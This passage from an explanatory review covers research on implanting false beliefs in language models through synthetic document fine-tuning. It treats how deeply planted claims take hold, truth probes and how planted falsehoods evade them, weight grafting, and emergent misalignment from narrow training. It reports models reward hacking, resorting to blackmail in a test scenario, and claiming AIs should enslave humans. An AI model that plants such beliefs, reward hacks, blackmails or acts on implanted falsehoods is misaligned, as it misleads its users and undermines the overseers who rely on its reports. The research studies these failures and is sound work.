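In every case, the model was also told to look for contradictions. None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the planted claims. In one transcript, the model wrote that 350°F is common advice for cakes, compared it with 450°F, and chose 450°F, the planted temperature.

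Models switched between the true and false versions of a claim during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. More reasoning therefore seems to strengthen whichever version already has more support in the model.

The longest useful reasoning was about 1,200 tokens, or less than a thousand words, because the model repeated itself beyond that. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen with a model that can reason productively for much longer. Slocum and colleagues also suggest that training may not have taught these models to question their own beliefs.

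### Why plausible claims are easier to implant

Plausibility affected almost every result, including those from probes of the models' activations. Models usually adopted planted claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but adding more continued to help with egregious claims. Egregious claims also needed more varied documents. When the researchers trained for the same number of steps on only 2,000 different documents, the more plausible claims did just as well, but the share of planted answers fell from 80% to 50% for an egregious claim about programmers' use of "ignore below" comments.

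The original model's ratings of each claim from 1 to 10 were poor predictors of whether SDF would work. The probability that the model assigned to the false option in two-choice questions before training was a better predictor, and accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. Among claims that the model would never state, some can therefore be closer to acceptance than others.

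High scores on claims about events after the end of the training data are weak evidence that SDF replaced an existing belief. The researchers chose surprising real events, so the original model often favoured the false version, in which the event didn't happen, before any fine-tuning. It also declined to answer direct questions about these events half the time, compared with 20% after fine-tuning, and the scores exclude those refusals.

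In model families ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted planted claims as readily as smaller ones, or more so. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning. The larger models' greater knowledge of the world apparently did not offset this.

### A false law used for problems and rejected in criticism

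The model trained on the false law of gravity is the clearest case of compartmentalisation in these experiments. Its training documents stated that Isaac Newton discovered an inverse cube law, $F = Gm_1m_2/r^3$, instead of the real inverse square law, $F = Gm_1m_2/r^2$. The model applied the inverse cube law in physics problems but called it false in a critique.

These are not two ways of asking for the same sentence. A physics problem requires the model to apply a formula to given numbers, and the false formula does this as easily as the true one. If the distance doubles, the force falls to an eighth instead of a quarter. Nothing in the calculation goes wrong. A critique invites the model to compare the law with other things it knows, such as the length of a planet's year. For a planet of mass $m$ in a circular orbit around a star of mass $M$, the inverse cube law gives

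$$\frac{mv^2}{r} = \frac{GMm}{r^3}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \frac{2\pi r}{v} = \frac{2\pi r^2}{\sqrt{GM}}$$

Under the planted inverse-cube law, a planet's year $T$ grows with the square of its distance from the Sun, while under the real law it grows with the power 3/2. Mars is 1.52 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so the real law gives the correct year of 1.88 Earth years, and the cube law gives about 2.3. A model that can recall the length of the Martian year could therefore refute the planted law, but solving an unrelated problem doesn't require that figure. This kind of check would explain why the critique exposed this claim and not the Kansas one, since few other facts depend on the result of a single vote, but nobody has shown that the model reasoned in this way.

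The split could also come from one weak belief and two tests of different difficulty. If the model were only moderately confident in the cube law, it might use the law in a calculation but not defend it in a critique. The pattern across claims fits this explanation quite well, because the least plausible claims fail both the critique and another demanding test, in which the model reads the true and false accounts side by side and chooses between them. Separate beliefs for separate tasks would be the better explanation if the claims ranked differently on different tests. For example, the gravity model might use its law more reliably than the Kansas model states its result, but be the only one of the two to reject its claim in a critique.

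A third possibility is that the gravity model, when asked to find a falsehood, picked out the most suspicious sentence regardless of what it believed. The request alone can't be enough, since the Kansas model received it and still missed the planted claim, but an unfamiliar law of gravity is more conspicuous than an election result. A good control would give the gravity model a text containing the correct inverse square law. If it called that false as well, its answer would show nothing about its belief. The example transcripts for the critique and debate tests all come from the Kansas model, so they don't show whether the gravity model named the correct law or only objected to the false one.

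The model's old knowledge can affect its later answers once a critique has brought it up. Slocum and colleagues asked models to criticise an answer containing the planted claim and then to answer the original question again. Belief in egregious claims fell substantially, and in some cases it fell further when the researchers attributed the answer to another model instead of to the model itself. David Lewis similarly described noticing that his beliefs about Princeton conflicted and revising them. But the model's weights don't change during a conversation, so it would start from the cube law again on the next physics problem.

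### Documents marked as false

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn the contents of a document without accepting them. They began every document with a warning that the document was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were wrong. Both warnings weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on other claims. More conspicuous wording, including a note that the document came from "Makebelievistan", was no more effective.

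The models could understand the warnings, and they easily recognised that the documents were false when the researchers asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy. They still learned the contents as true. This may be because the training loss rewards the model for predicting the text that follows the warning, and nothing in the data contradicts that text. The model doesn't need to change its predictions elsewhere to take account of the warning.

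Telling the model to pretend had a much stronger effect. The researchers trained a model on synthetic chats in which the system prompt described the false account, called it false, and told the model to act as if it were true. When they then questioned the model without the system prompt, it no longer gave the planted answers for any class of claim. Tests of other combinations showed that both the instruction and the chat format mattered.

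| | In documents | In chats |
|---|---|---|
| Marked as false | Weakens belief in egregious claims only | Weakens belief in egregious claims only |
| With an instruction to pretend | Prevents belief in egregious claims and weakens some others | Prevents belief in every class |

Slocum and colleagues suggest that, with the instruction, training changes a part of the model that handles role-play and leaves its ordinary answers alone. A simpler explanation would be that the instruction makes the false answers easy to predict, so the loss is already low and training changes little. This can't be the whole explanation, because the longer warning also summarised the false account in advance and the models still came to believe the plausible claims. Unlike a warning, the instruction also gives the model a reason to say something it doesn't believe. A chat may strengthen this effect because the assistant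 itself is speaking, while a document has some other author.

When Villegas-Suarez and colleagues deleted the instruction to assert a falsehood before fine-tuning, they got the opposite result, and their models kept asserting it. The two studies differ in other ways, but together they suggest that the instruction has to be present during training. The model can then learn the false answers as a response to that instruction, whereas without it, training has to make those answers more likely in ordinary conversation.

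The researchers also trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF before implanting the claims, but this did not reduce the models' belief in those claims.

### Grafting a belief onto a finished model

Most SDF experiments start from a model that has already learned to act as an assistant. This later training, called post-training, may itself suffer when researchers add a false belief on top of it. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, avoid this by training the adapter on the earlier, pretrained version of the model. They then add the resulting change in weights, $\Delta$, to the finished assistant:

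$$\theta_{\text{graft}} = \theta_{\text{post}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{post}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{base}}$ and $\theta_{\text{post}}$ are the weights before and after post-training. The right-hand side adds the false belief and the existing post-training to the pretrained model. This approximates implanting the belief before post-training, without the large amount of compute needed to run that stage again.

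The researchers compared this with ordinary SDF on the assistant, using five false claims and Qwen3-14B. They also measured two kinds of damage. To test whether a model could still distinguish real things from names they had invented, they asked it about both and subtracted the average probability it gave to the invented ones being real from the average for the real ones. They call a fall in this gap "reality drift". To test whether its preferences were still stable, they fitted a statistical model to its choices between pairs of items and averaged $|2P - 1|$, where $P$ is the probability of preferring one item to the other. This is 0 when either choice is equally likely and 1 when the choice is certain. The table shows all scores out of 100.

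| Model | Belief in the false claims | Real–invented gap | Strength of preferences | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.8 | 87.3 | 65.3 | 78.9 |
| Graft | 81.8 | 80.5 | 60.1 | 78.1 |
| Ordinary SDF, stopped early | 84.2 | 60.3 | 33.1 | 66.3 |
| Ordinary SDF | 92.8 | 67.4 | 30.6 | 63.6 |

Stopping ordinary SDF early produces about the same strength of belief as the graft but does much more damage, so a stronger belief does not fully explain the damage.

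In a separate experiment that trained hidden behaviours into the same model, ordinary SDF raised the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%, though no document had mentioned him. A model in this state may accept a planted claim partly because it has become worse at rejecting fiction in general. Similarly, in a test of contradictory beliefs, a model whose preferences have weakened may give inconsistent answers because of the damage, not because it keeps two beliefs apart. *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes a related problem in smaller models. A model with 3 billion parameters carried a planted claim over to related beliefs but also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion parameters kept unrelated beliefs unchanged but didn't always update the related ones.

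Slocum and colleagues probably avoided much of this damage by tagging their documents. When Nutter and colleagues added such a tag to ordinary SDF, the average probability of an invented thing being real fell from 58.8% to 27.7%. The trained behaviour also weakened by about 13 points.

Grafting also provides evidence against one form of compartmentalisation. The adapter was trained only on documents, in a model that had not yet become an assistant, yet the finished assistant still gave the planted answers in conversation. The change therefore can't depend entirely on the document format or on the exact weights it was trained with. However, a graft is an imperfect substitute for implanting the belief before post-training. Implanting an animal-welfare behaviour at that earlier stage raised the model's belief in invented things by only about 5 points, while the graft avoided just a third of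 the drift that ordinary SDF caused.

### When new facts do not change behaviour

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a 2026 paper from a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, seems to contradict the success of SDF on practical tasks. It compared training on conversations expressing liberal or conservative views with SDF on factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Training on the conversations shifted the models' answers less as questions moved further from the training topics, but it still changed their behaviour on a practical test of gender bias. SDF changed the sentiment of answers to closely related questions, but not answers to loosely related ones or behaviour on practical tasks.

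Part of the difference comes from what the tasks require. Code for a smart oven needs a temperature, so a model that believes 450°F is standard can use that belief directly. A model could learn from documents that factory farming is worse than it had thought and still recommend the same dinner, because the fact doesn't determine how much weight to give animals when someone asks for a recipe. Conversations that express a political outlook more directly train a model in how to weigh such concerns. The lack of change in behaviour is therefore weaker evidence that the model hasn't integrated the belief than oven code with a temperature other than 450°F would be.

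The format of the training data may also contribute. *From Style to Facts*, a large study of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, found that knowledge taught through questions and answers generalises much better than knowledge taught through documents or articles. But Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic chats only matched documents when the loss covered both the user's and the assistant's messages, and did worse with the usual loss on the assistant's replies alone. The workshop study changed the topic, the format and the practical task together, so it can't show that preferences in general spread further than facts.

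In a more controlled setting, some grafted models accepted what their training documents said about the world but acted on it less than models trained with ordinary SDF. Nutter and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing a hidden behaviour, such as self-promotion, and scored how strongly the model displayed it. Ordinary SDF raised the average score from 27 to 75, while grafting raised it only to 43. Yet the grafted models were, if anything, slightly more certain that the companies and other things invented for the documents were real. The models were then trained on conversations that taught them to conceal the behaviour but included some examples of it, after which the difference between the two methods fell from 32 points to 2.

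These results also show that documents can change behaviour, at least when they describe how an AI model behaves. Hu, Wright and colleagues report preliminary evidence of the same kind in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. Their documents discussed Claude's tendency to reward hack without demonstrating it, and training on them could make reward hacking more or less frequent. Unlike a document about factory farming, a document about the assistant describes how the model's own character behaves.

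The effect can depend on later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before alignment training, which teaches models how to behave. Two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Later training can also weaken the effect. Nutter and colleagues trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about a set of principles and tested it in a scenario where it could blackmail someone. Before it was trained to follow instructions, the model never used blackmail, while a control model did so 19% of the time. After instruction training, the rate was 31.5% for the model trained on the documents and 37% for the control. Grafting the effect of the documents onto the control model after instruction training lowered its rate to 1.2%.

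## What internal activations show about the old belief

A model that keeps giving 450°F under pressure may still represent 350°F as true but no longer use it. Its answers can't show whether this is the case, so researchers also examine its activations, mostly with truth probes. The results depend heavily on which statements they use to train the probe.

### How a truth probe works

For each statement labelled true or false, researchers record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, when the model has processed the whole statement. This gives a vector $a$, which in Llama 3.3 70B contains 8,192 numbers. The probe converts it into a score between 0 and 1:

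$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot a + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in $a$, and $b$ is a constant. A score above 0.5 counts as "true". Logistic regression finds the $w$ and $b$ that best fit the labels. Mass-mean probing is simpler and subtracts the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones:

$$w = \mu_T - \mu_F$$

With 8,192 weights and 200 training statements, some choice of $w$ will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The probe's scores are therefore evidence about truth only if it also works on new statements about other subjects.

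A probe that can tell true statements from false ones shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it to answer. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares probes with the model's own answers in OLMo 2 7B, an openly released model, using $d'$, a measure that is zero when true and false statements are indistinguishable and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For negated statements about geography, probes on the pretrained model scored 4.54 and its answers scored 0.80, which correspond to about 99% and 66% correct for a judge with no bias towards either answer. Supervised fine-tuning raised the answers to 3.36, or about 95% correct, while the probes stayed at their ceiling. For affirmative statements on diverse facts, the gap was already small before fine-tuning, at 2.15 for the probes and 1.79 for the answers.

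Fine-tuning can therefore change how a model turns what it represents into an answer without changing the representation much. In this case it made the answers more accurate. Training on 450°F could in principle make them less accurate, so that the model still represents 350°F as true but no longer gives it as the answer.

### Planted claims under a standard probe

Slocum and colleagues tested for this by training logistic regression probes on layer 35 of the fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B. The training set was 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions, unrelated to the planted claims, about entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. The probes also worked on other collections of simple true and false statements.

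The researchers then applied the probes to two-option questions about each planted claim, such as whether gravity follows an inverse square or an inverse cube law. They recorded the activations once with the original answer filled in and once with the planted one. A question counted towards the planted belief only if the probe classed the planted answer as true and the original answer as false. Random classification would meet this criterion a quarter of the time.

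After SDF, the probes often wrongly classified the planted answer as true and the original answer as false for most claims, except the egregious ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the old belief remains unchanged beneath the new one.

But models that had only received a persuasive prompt also scored highly, even though their weights were unchanged and they often dropped the claim when challenged. A reading of "true" on this test therefore isn't enough to show a deeply held belief. The probe may be detecting whether the answer is the one the model was about to give. It reads the activations at the answer letter, and a model that predicts "B" may process "B" differently from "A", whatever led to that prediction.

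The instruction to doubt their training lowered the probe's readings much more for prompted models than for SDF models. This matches the models' behaviour, and Slocum and colleagues count such agreement as evidence of belief. However, we would also see this agreement if the probe were tracking the answer the model intends to give.

The probe results were less clear when the claims appeared in ordinary chat replies. After SDF, the probes moderately favoured the planted versions, but they also often classified the false versions as true in the original model, so they probably work less well in that format.

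### Probes trained to catch planted falsehoods

A planted falsehood can resemble a truth overall and still differ from it in some consistent way. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues trained what they call adversarial probes:

1. Implant 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B.
2. Add 20 further topics on which the model received no new training.
3. Train a probe at layer 15 to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics.
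4. Test it on the remaining topic, and repeat with each topic left out in turn.

This time the planted falsehoods are labelled false. The planted truths are a control, because a probe that rejected everything the model had recently learned would misclassify them. The probe also has to classify the untouched topics correctly.

| Probe | Topics used to train it | Result for claims planted by SDF |
|---|---|---|
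| Standard | General knowledge only | Classes most as true, except egregious ones |
| Adversarial | Planted falsehoods, planted truths and untouched topics | Classes most as false, but misses all the events after the model's training data ends and three of the five earlier events |
| Adversarial, without planted truths | Planted falsehoods and untouched topics | Catches more of the earlier events, but still misses some of them and all the later ones |

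Slocum and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they describe the claims that escape detection as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge. The test shows that no direction learned from the other 59 topics carried over to the held-out one, but a direction that works for that claim alone could still exist. Such a direction would be a poor candidate for a general representation of truth, so this possibility matters less here.

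The standard and adversarial results also come from different models. One has 70 billion parameters and was given a single planted claim, while the other has 8 billion parameters and was given forty. The smaller model may have learned each claim less well, although the researchers found that belief depth stayed constant or increased with model size.

### Disbelief or a mark left by training

Slocum and colleagues warn that the adversarial result doesn't prove the model knew the truth all along, because quirks of training could also make false claims look different. There is good evidence that training does produce such quirks.

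One possible mark is recency. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose probes could tell early from late training groups, repeated the test with low-rank adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, the model used for the adversarial probes. Accuracy was about 85%, but it fell to chance when they mixed all the groups from the start. So if the planted truths and falsehoods went into the model together, recency can't separate them, and the planted truths work as a control for it. Without the planted truths, the probe can use recency, which may be why it then catches more claims.

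SDF also makes the planted topic more prominent in a model's activations on unrelated text. Slocum and colleagues ran a small Qwen3 model on 2,000 samples of web text before and after training it with a version of SDF that left out the tag and the added web pages, and averaged the difference in activations. When they decoded that difference into words, many of the top 20 related to the planted claim. Adding more of this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made the model write text resembling the training documents.

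This prominence doesn't seem to involve a judgement about whether the planted claim is true. When the researchers told models that they had recently been fine-tuned on false information and asked them to identify it, the models sometimes named the planted claim. They named it about equally often when told that the information was true. If the models had recognised the claim as false, they should have named it more often when asked about false information.

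Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to see what the adversarial direction consists of. This is a separate network that breaks activations into features, which researchers can interpret from the texts that activate them. Unsurprisingly, some of the features that counted against truth responded to false geography and history or to conspiracy theories. Another responded to hypothetical scenarios, such as a snail crawling around the moon. Two of the features that counted in favour of truth responded to things being normal, conventional or cautious.

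The last pair is suspect because the synthetic documents use words for surprise far more often than ordinary web text. A document may say that researchers were astonished by how Roman concrete heals. The probe could then flag the claim because the model associates it with astonishment. Planted truths control for this only if their documents used such words equally often. A better control would implant true but surprising facts, using documents that emphasise the surprise. If the probe flagged those too, it would be detecting a writing style.

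Very high probe accuracy doesn't rule out such confusions. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports how well probes separated honest from dishonest conditions in five models, measured by AUC, the chance that a random case of one kind scores above a random case of the other. The best probes reached an AUC of 0.725 to 0.838 before fine-tuning, which raised it by 0.162 to 0.275. In four of the models, probes trained on one set of questions scored above 0.99 on another. But the paper acknowledges that the gain could reflect signatures of the fine-tuning instead of a stronger representation of honesty. Transfer to new questions doesn't exclude this, since such signatures would probably appear there too.

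The two kinds of probe support different conclusions for different claims. Egregious claims often fail the standard probe, which was not trained on planted claims and so could not have learned to recognise them. They also do worst when the model has to criticise them. A surviving old belief is the most natural explanation for both results. Subtle claims, such as the one about Roman concrete, mostly pass the standard probe but fail the adversarial one, and a mark left by training explains this at least as well as disbelief does. The most plausible claims pass both, though the model had no old belief about events after its training data ended.

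### Neighbouring and negated claims

If a planted claim has changed what a model represents as true, statements that follow from it should also look more true, and their negations less true. One researcher tested this on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, using a mass-mean probe at the middle layer. The probe, trained on Spanish–English translations, averaged 93.5% accuracy across the test sets for the larger model.

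The false claims were bad advice on baking cakes, the 2024 discovery of a dwarf planet called MakeMake II, and the idea that the results of mathematical expressions depend on location. Each claim had 20 likely consequences and their negations. One consequence of the planet's discovery was that school science curricula had changed by 2025. The table shows average probe scores before and after SDF.

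| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Consequences | Negated consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake advice | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.40 → 0.34 |
| Cake advice | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 | 0.40 → 0.35 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.38 → 0.38 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 | 0.29 → 0.26 |
| Mathematics | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 | 0.59 → 0.37 |
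| Mathematics | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.54 → 0.28 |

The claims always moved towards true. Their consequences also moved towards true in all three cases in the 3B model, but clearly did so only for mathematics in the 8B model. The cake advice in the 8B model looks like learning without integration, since the claim gained 0.38 while its consequences lost 0.02. But each figure averages at most 20 statements, so changes of a few hundredths could easily be noise.

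There are also signs that the probe measures something other than degrees of belief. It gave the sentence about the invented planet a score of 0.94 in the 3B model before any training on it, perhaps because the sentence sounds like plausible news. The scores for a statement and its negation should sum to 1, but the averages for consequences and negations summed to between 0.87 and 1.23 before training and between 0.80 and 1.25 afterwards. The probe does poorly on coherence, one of the standards that Herrmann and Levinstein propose for belief-like representations, so its readings are better evidence of the direction of a change than of its size.

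In the same experiments, planting a falsehood made ordinary truths and falsehoods harder to separate. On 40 simple statements, such as that the Great Wall is in China or that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*, the average gap between true and false in the 8B model fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The researcher concluded that false facts in particular cause the damage, since training on two sets of ordinary conversations barely changed the gap. But training on a dataset of mathematical reasoning lowered it to 0.75, nearly as much as the false facts did on average, so a large shift in subject matter might be enough. The narrowing itself is probably real, because it persisted when the researcher retrained the probe after fine-tuning, and Sutradhar and Roger found that SDF weakened a model's ability to distinguish real things from fictional ones.

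Strong initial beliefs did little to prevent change. Across 360 measurements, scores near 0 or 1 tended to move further than those in the middle. Some of this is unavoidable, because a score of 0.95 has little room to rise, and an extreme score is more likely to be partly due to chance. But unrelated control statements showed no such trend, which suggests that chance isn't the whole explanation.

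### Raising the dose of false text

SDF normally uses documents that all support the false claim. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the proportion of text that did. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on text about 52 well-known facts, in styles from encyclopedia entries to social media posts. In a share $\rho$ of the text, they replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as naming Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France.

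| Share of false text | False answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, and about 64% at most |

Ambiguous answers, which matched neither version, stayed at roughly 25 to 35% throughout. Churina and colleagues take this to mean that false text replaces a belief instead of making the model uncertain. The measure can't show that, because a model equally likely to answer Paris or Marseille would still name one of them every time, and none of its answers would count as ambiguous.

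For a finer measure, the researchers compared the log-probabilities of the two answers:

$$\Delta LL = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the correct answer and $y^-$ the false one. The model counts as having flipped when $\Delta LL$ falls below zero. Flips came suddenly after long periods of stability. When the training text was entirely false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. Some of this suddenness may come from the scoring, since even a smoothly declining $\Delta LL$ crosses zero at a single moment.

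The 2025 abstract of *Layer of Truth* describes linear probes trained before and after exposure to the false text. The 2026 paper uses the logit lens for its layer-by-layer results, which therefore show which answer leads as the next word, not which statement looks true. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the correct answer lost its lead mainly in layers 25 to 36, the last third of the network. With 10% false text, it kept an average lead of 3 to 4 points in the late layers. With 50%, it trailed by about 1.5 points at the end, and with 100%, by about 7.3.

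The layer at which the new answer overtook the old one varied widely between facts. In one question, "okapi" overtook "zebra" as early as layer 9, whereas "cheetah" stayed ahead of "tiger" as the fastest animal until layer 26. The cheetah example is the closest the study comes to finding an old belief that survives inside the model, since the right answer led through most of the network and fell behind near the end.

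Patching, which here meant replacing the activations at one layer with those from a clean model, restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 56.8% of cases. It helped less when the false preference was stronger. These results don't show that the altered model has kept the correct answer, because the inserted activations may already contain it, as in the experiments with invented biographies.

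The heavier doses also damaged the models more generally. Early in training, models defended their false answers with coherent arguments, such as that helium has four protons. After more than 1,000 steps, the false answers remained, but the explanations broke down into loops and fragments. Scores on a test of everyday reasoning also fell sharply. All the training text concerned the 52 facts, with no ordinary web pages mixed in, so the results at the highest doses are weak evidence about the effect of the same errors scattered through a normal dataset.

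### Belief or a collection of tendencies

Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth by behaviour, robustness and representation together. If a model uses a claim in unrelated tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it as it represents ordinary truths, they see good grounds for calling it a belief. A model that is only acting could produce the behaviour, and a prompt can produce the probe reading, but it seems less likely that something shallow could pass all three tests. Sutradhar and Roger's results partly agree. Using another method of decoding activations, the Jacobian lens, they found little sign that a model trained on a false claim internally flagged it as false.

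Critics reply that a model has no well-defined belief to measure, only a collection of belief-like tendencies that may not agree. One critic replicated SDF on Llama 3.3 70B with a false claim about honey spoiling, then instructed the original model to pretend the claim was true. The pretending model scored 100% on all four standard behavioural measures and outscored the fine-tuned one, so high scores on these measures are weak evidence of belief. Slocum and colleagues' later, harder tests do rule out pretending, which failed once the model had to scrutinise its reasoning.

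To distinguish belief from pretence, the same critic tested the claim that undiluted bleach is a good sports drink, which would be harmful to act on. A model that is only playing along should stop when the user says they are about to drink it. The result was hard to interpret because the fine-tuned model seemed not to have learned the claim well. Harmful behaviour doesn't prove belief either, since DeepSeek's R1 model went along with a harmful request in a scenario that its own reasoning described as fictional.

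Another objection is that the belief may change with the context. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that researchers often establish what a model believes in one setting and assume it believes the same in another. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade it otherwise. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. With the role-play prompts of a common honesty benchmark, asking Gemini to stop role-playing almost always brought it back to its own identity. They suggest that the plain statement had really changed what Gemini believed for the length of the conversation.

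On this view, a probe reading in favour of 350°F on a neutral question doesn't show what the model believes while writing a trade manual. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger. The model may represent its answer as false and give it anyway, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Its output would be the same in both cases, and so would a probe reading taken without the trigger. To tell these apart, researchers would have to apply the probe with the trigger present, after checking that the probe still works on ordinary facts in that condition.

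One way to decide between the two sides is to train a probe on ordinary truths, confirm that it works in handouts, blogs, chats and role-play, and apply it to the planted temperature in each. If the probe's reading for that temperature stayed the same across these settings and predicted which tasks would use 450°F, that would favour a single belief. If the reading changed with the setting while the readings for ordinary facts did not, context would be part of the belief. If the reading failed to predict behaviour in any setting, it would be better to speak of separate tendencies.

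Intervening on the activations would be a stronger test than reading them. If shifting them along the probe's direction changed the recipe, the bakery budget and the critique together, all three would draw on one representation. If it changed only the choice between "A" and "B", the direction would be specific to multiple-choice questions.

Later training can also reveal differences that questioning misses. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their training environments. A model that had fully absorbed this should have been able to learn reward hacking without becoming worse in other ways. But the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow narrow training. This supports the critics, although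 the documents taught an attitude towards a behaviour, which may be harder to implant than a fact about ovens. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that, among models that all gave the false answer, misalignment rose with surviving belief in the true fact, which is a reason to take internal readings seriously.

Trying to restore an old belief may be the most direct test of whether it survives. The 2025 abstract of *Layer of Truth* lists reversibility with clean data among its measures. Suppose a model trained on 450°F returned to 350°F after a few hundred correct documents, while a model with no earlier knowledge of the subject needed several thousand to learn a comparable fact. The first model would then have kept the old temperature in some form, even if every probe had classed it as false.

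## Models trained to assert what they still represent as false

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained models on harmless falsehoods, such as that cakes bake at 450°F. The models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and the effect was stronger when they still represented the trained claims as false, for example by representing 350°F as the true baking temperature. The researchers think this mismatch causes the harm, but the way they produced the false answers allows another explanation.

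### Harm that spreads from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful or dishonest behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow data. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

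The same code did not have this effect when the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why the effects of narrow training spread. The paper also cites evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. Comparisons within one study are therefore safer than comparisons between studies.

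### Five levels of wrongness

Insecure code and bad medical advice are harmful in themselves. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues asked whether answers that are merely false could have the same effect. They used school mathematics problems, cooking questions, questions about the rules of 45 sports, and trivia questions that Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) had compiled for a study of conditional misalignment, which appears only when a prompt resembles the training data. They built the datasets as follows:

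1. Instruct a model to answer each question wrongly but confidently, without hinting that the answer is wrong.
2. Have the same model rewrite each answer three times, making it more wrong each time.
3. Have another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and sort the versions into five levels.
4. Delete the instructions, leaving only questions and answers.
5. Fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each level, and one more on correct answers.

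When the question is where to see the Eiffel Tower, a level 1 answer is Madrid, and a level 5 answer is that it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico. In mathematics, the rating depends on the reasoning as well as the result. One problem is to find 90% of half of 240, which is 108. A level 1 solution correctly sets up 120 × 0.90 but gives 110. A level 5 solution doubles the 240, changes the 90% to 10%, multiplies by 0.5 for no stated reason and arrives at 240.

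The researchers mainly used Qwen3.6-27B, which they trained with low-rank adapters. They tested it on Betley and colleagues' questions and on a second set by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), from *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). In mathematics, misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on the mildest errors to over 60% after training on the worst. In all four subjects, misalignment was higher when the original model had assigned lower probability to the trained answers. The correlations were above 0.8 on the Betley questions and above 0.7 on the AISI questions. The models lost little general ability, so a loss of ability doesn't seem to explain the harmful answers.

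These correlations can't separate disbelief from wrongness, because the researchers varied both together. A level 5 answer is harder to believe than a level 1 answer, but it is also more absurd and has probably been through more rounds of instructions to make it worse. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, cars and other subjects, and found a difference in the opposite direction, with subtle errors leading to slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. Part of this difference may come from the scoring, since models trained on obvious errors more often gave absurd replies, which counted as incoherent instead of misaligned.

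### Three measures of one belief

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared three measures of what the models believed, using questions that were not in the training data.

| Measure | Before training on wrong answers | After training on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free answers | Not the point of comparison | About as wrong as the training data |
| Multiple choice | Favours the truth, most clearly over the wrongest answers | Still favours the truth |
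| Truth probe | Separates the wrongest answers from the truth most easily | Has more trouble separating the trained kind of error from the truth, especially at high levels |

The multiple-choice questions offered the true answer and one answer from each level of wrongness. The researchers rotated the options through the letters A to F, so a preference for a particular letter can't explain the result.

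They call the disagreement between the measures "internal inconsistency", because a model writes one answer, chooses another when given options, and has activations that fully match neither. Both the disagreement and the misalignment increased as the training data became more wrong, which led them to suggest that the disagreement causes the misalignment. But some of the disagreement could arise because training on written answers generalised poorly to multiple-choice questions.

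### One false fact at a time

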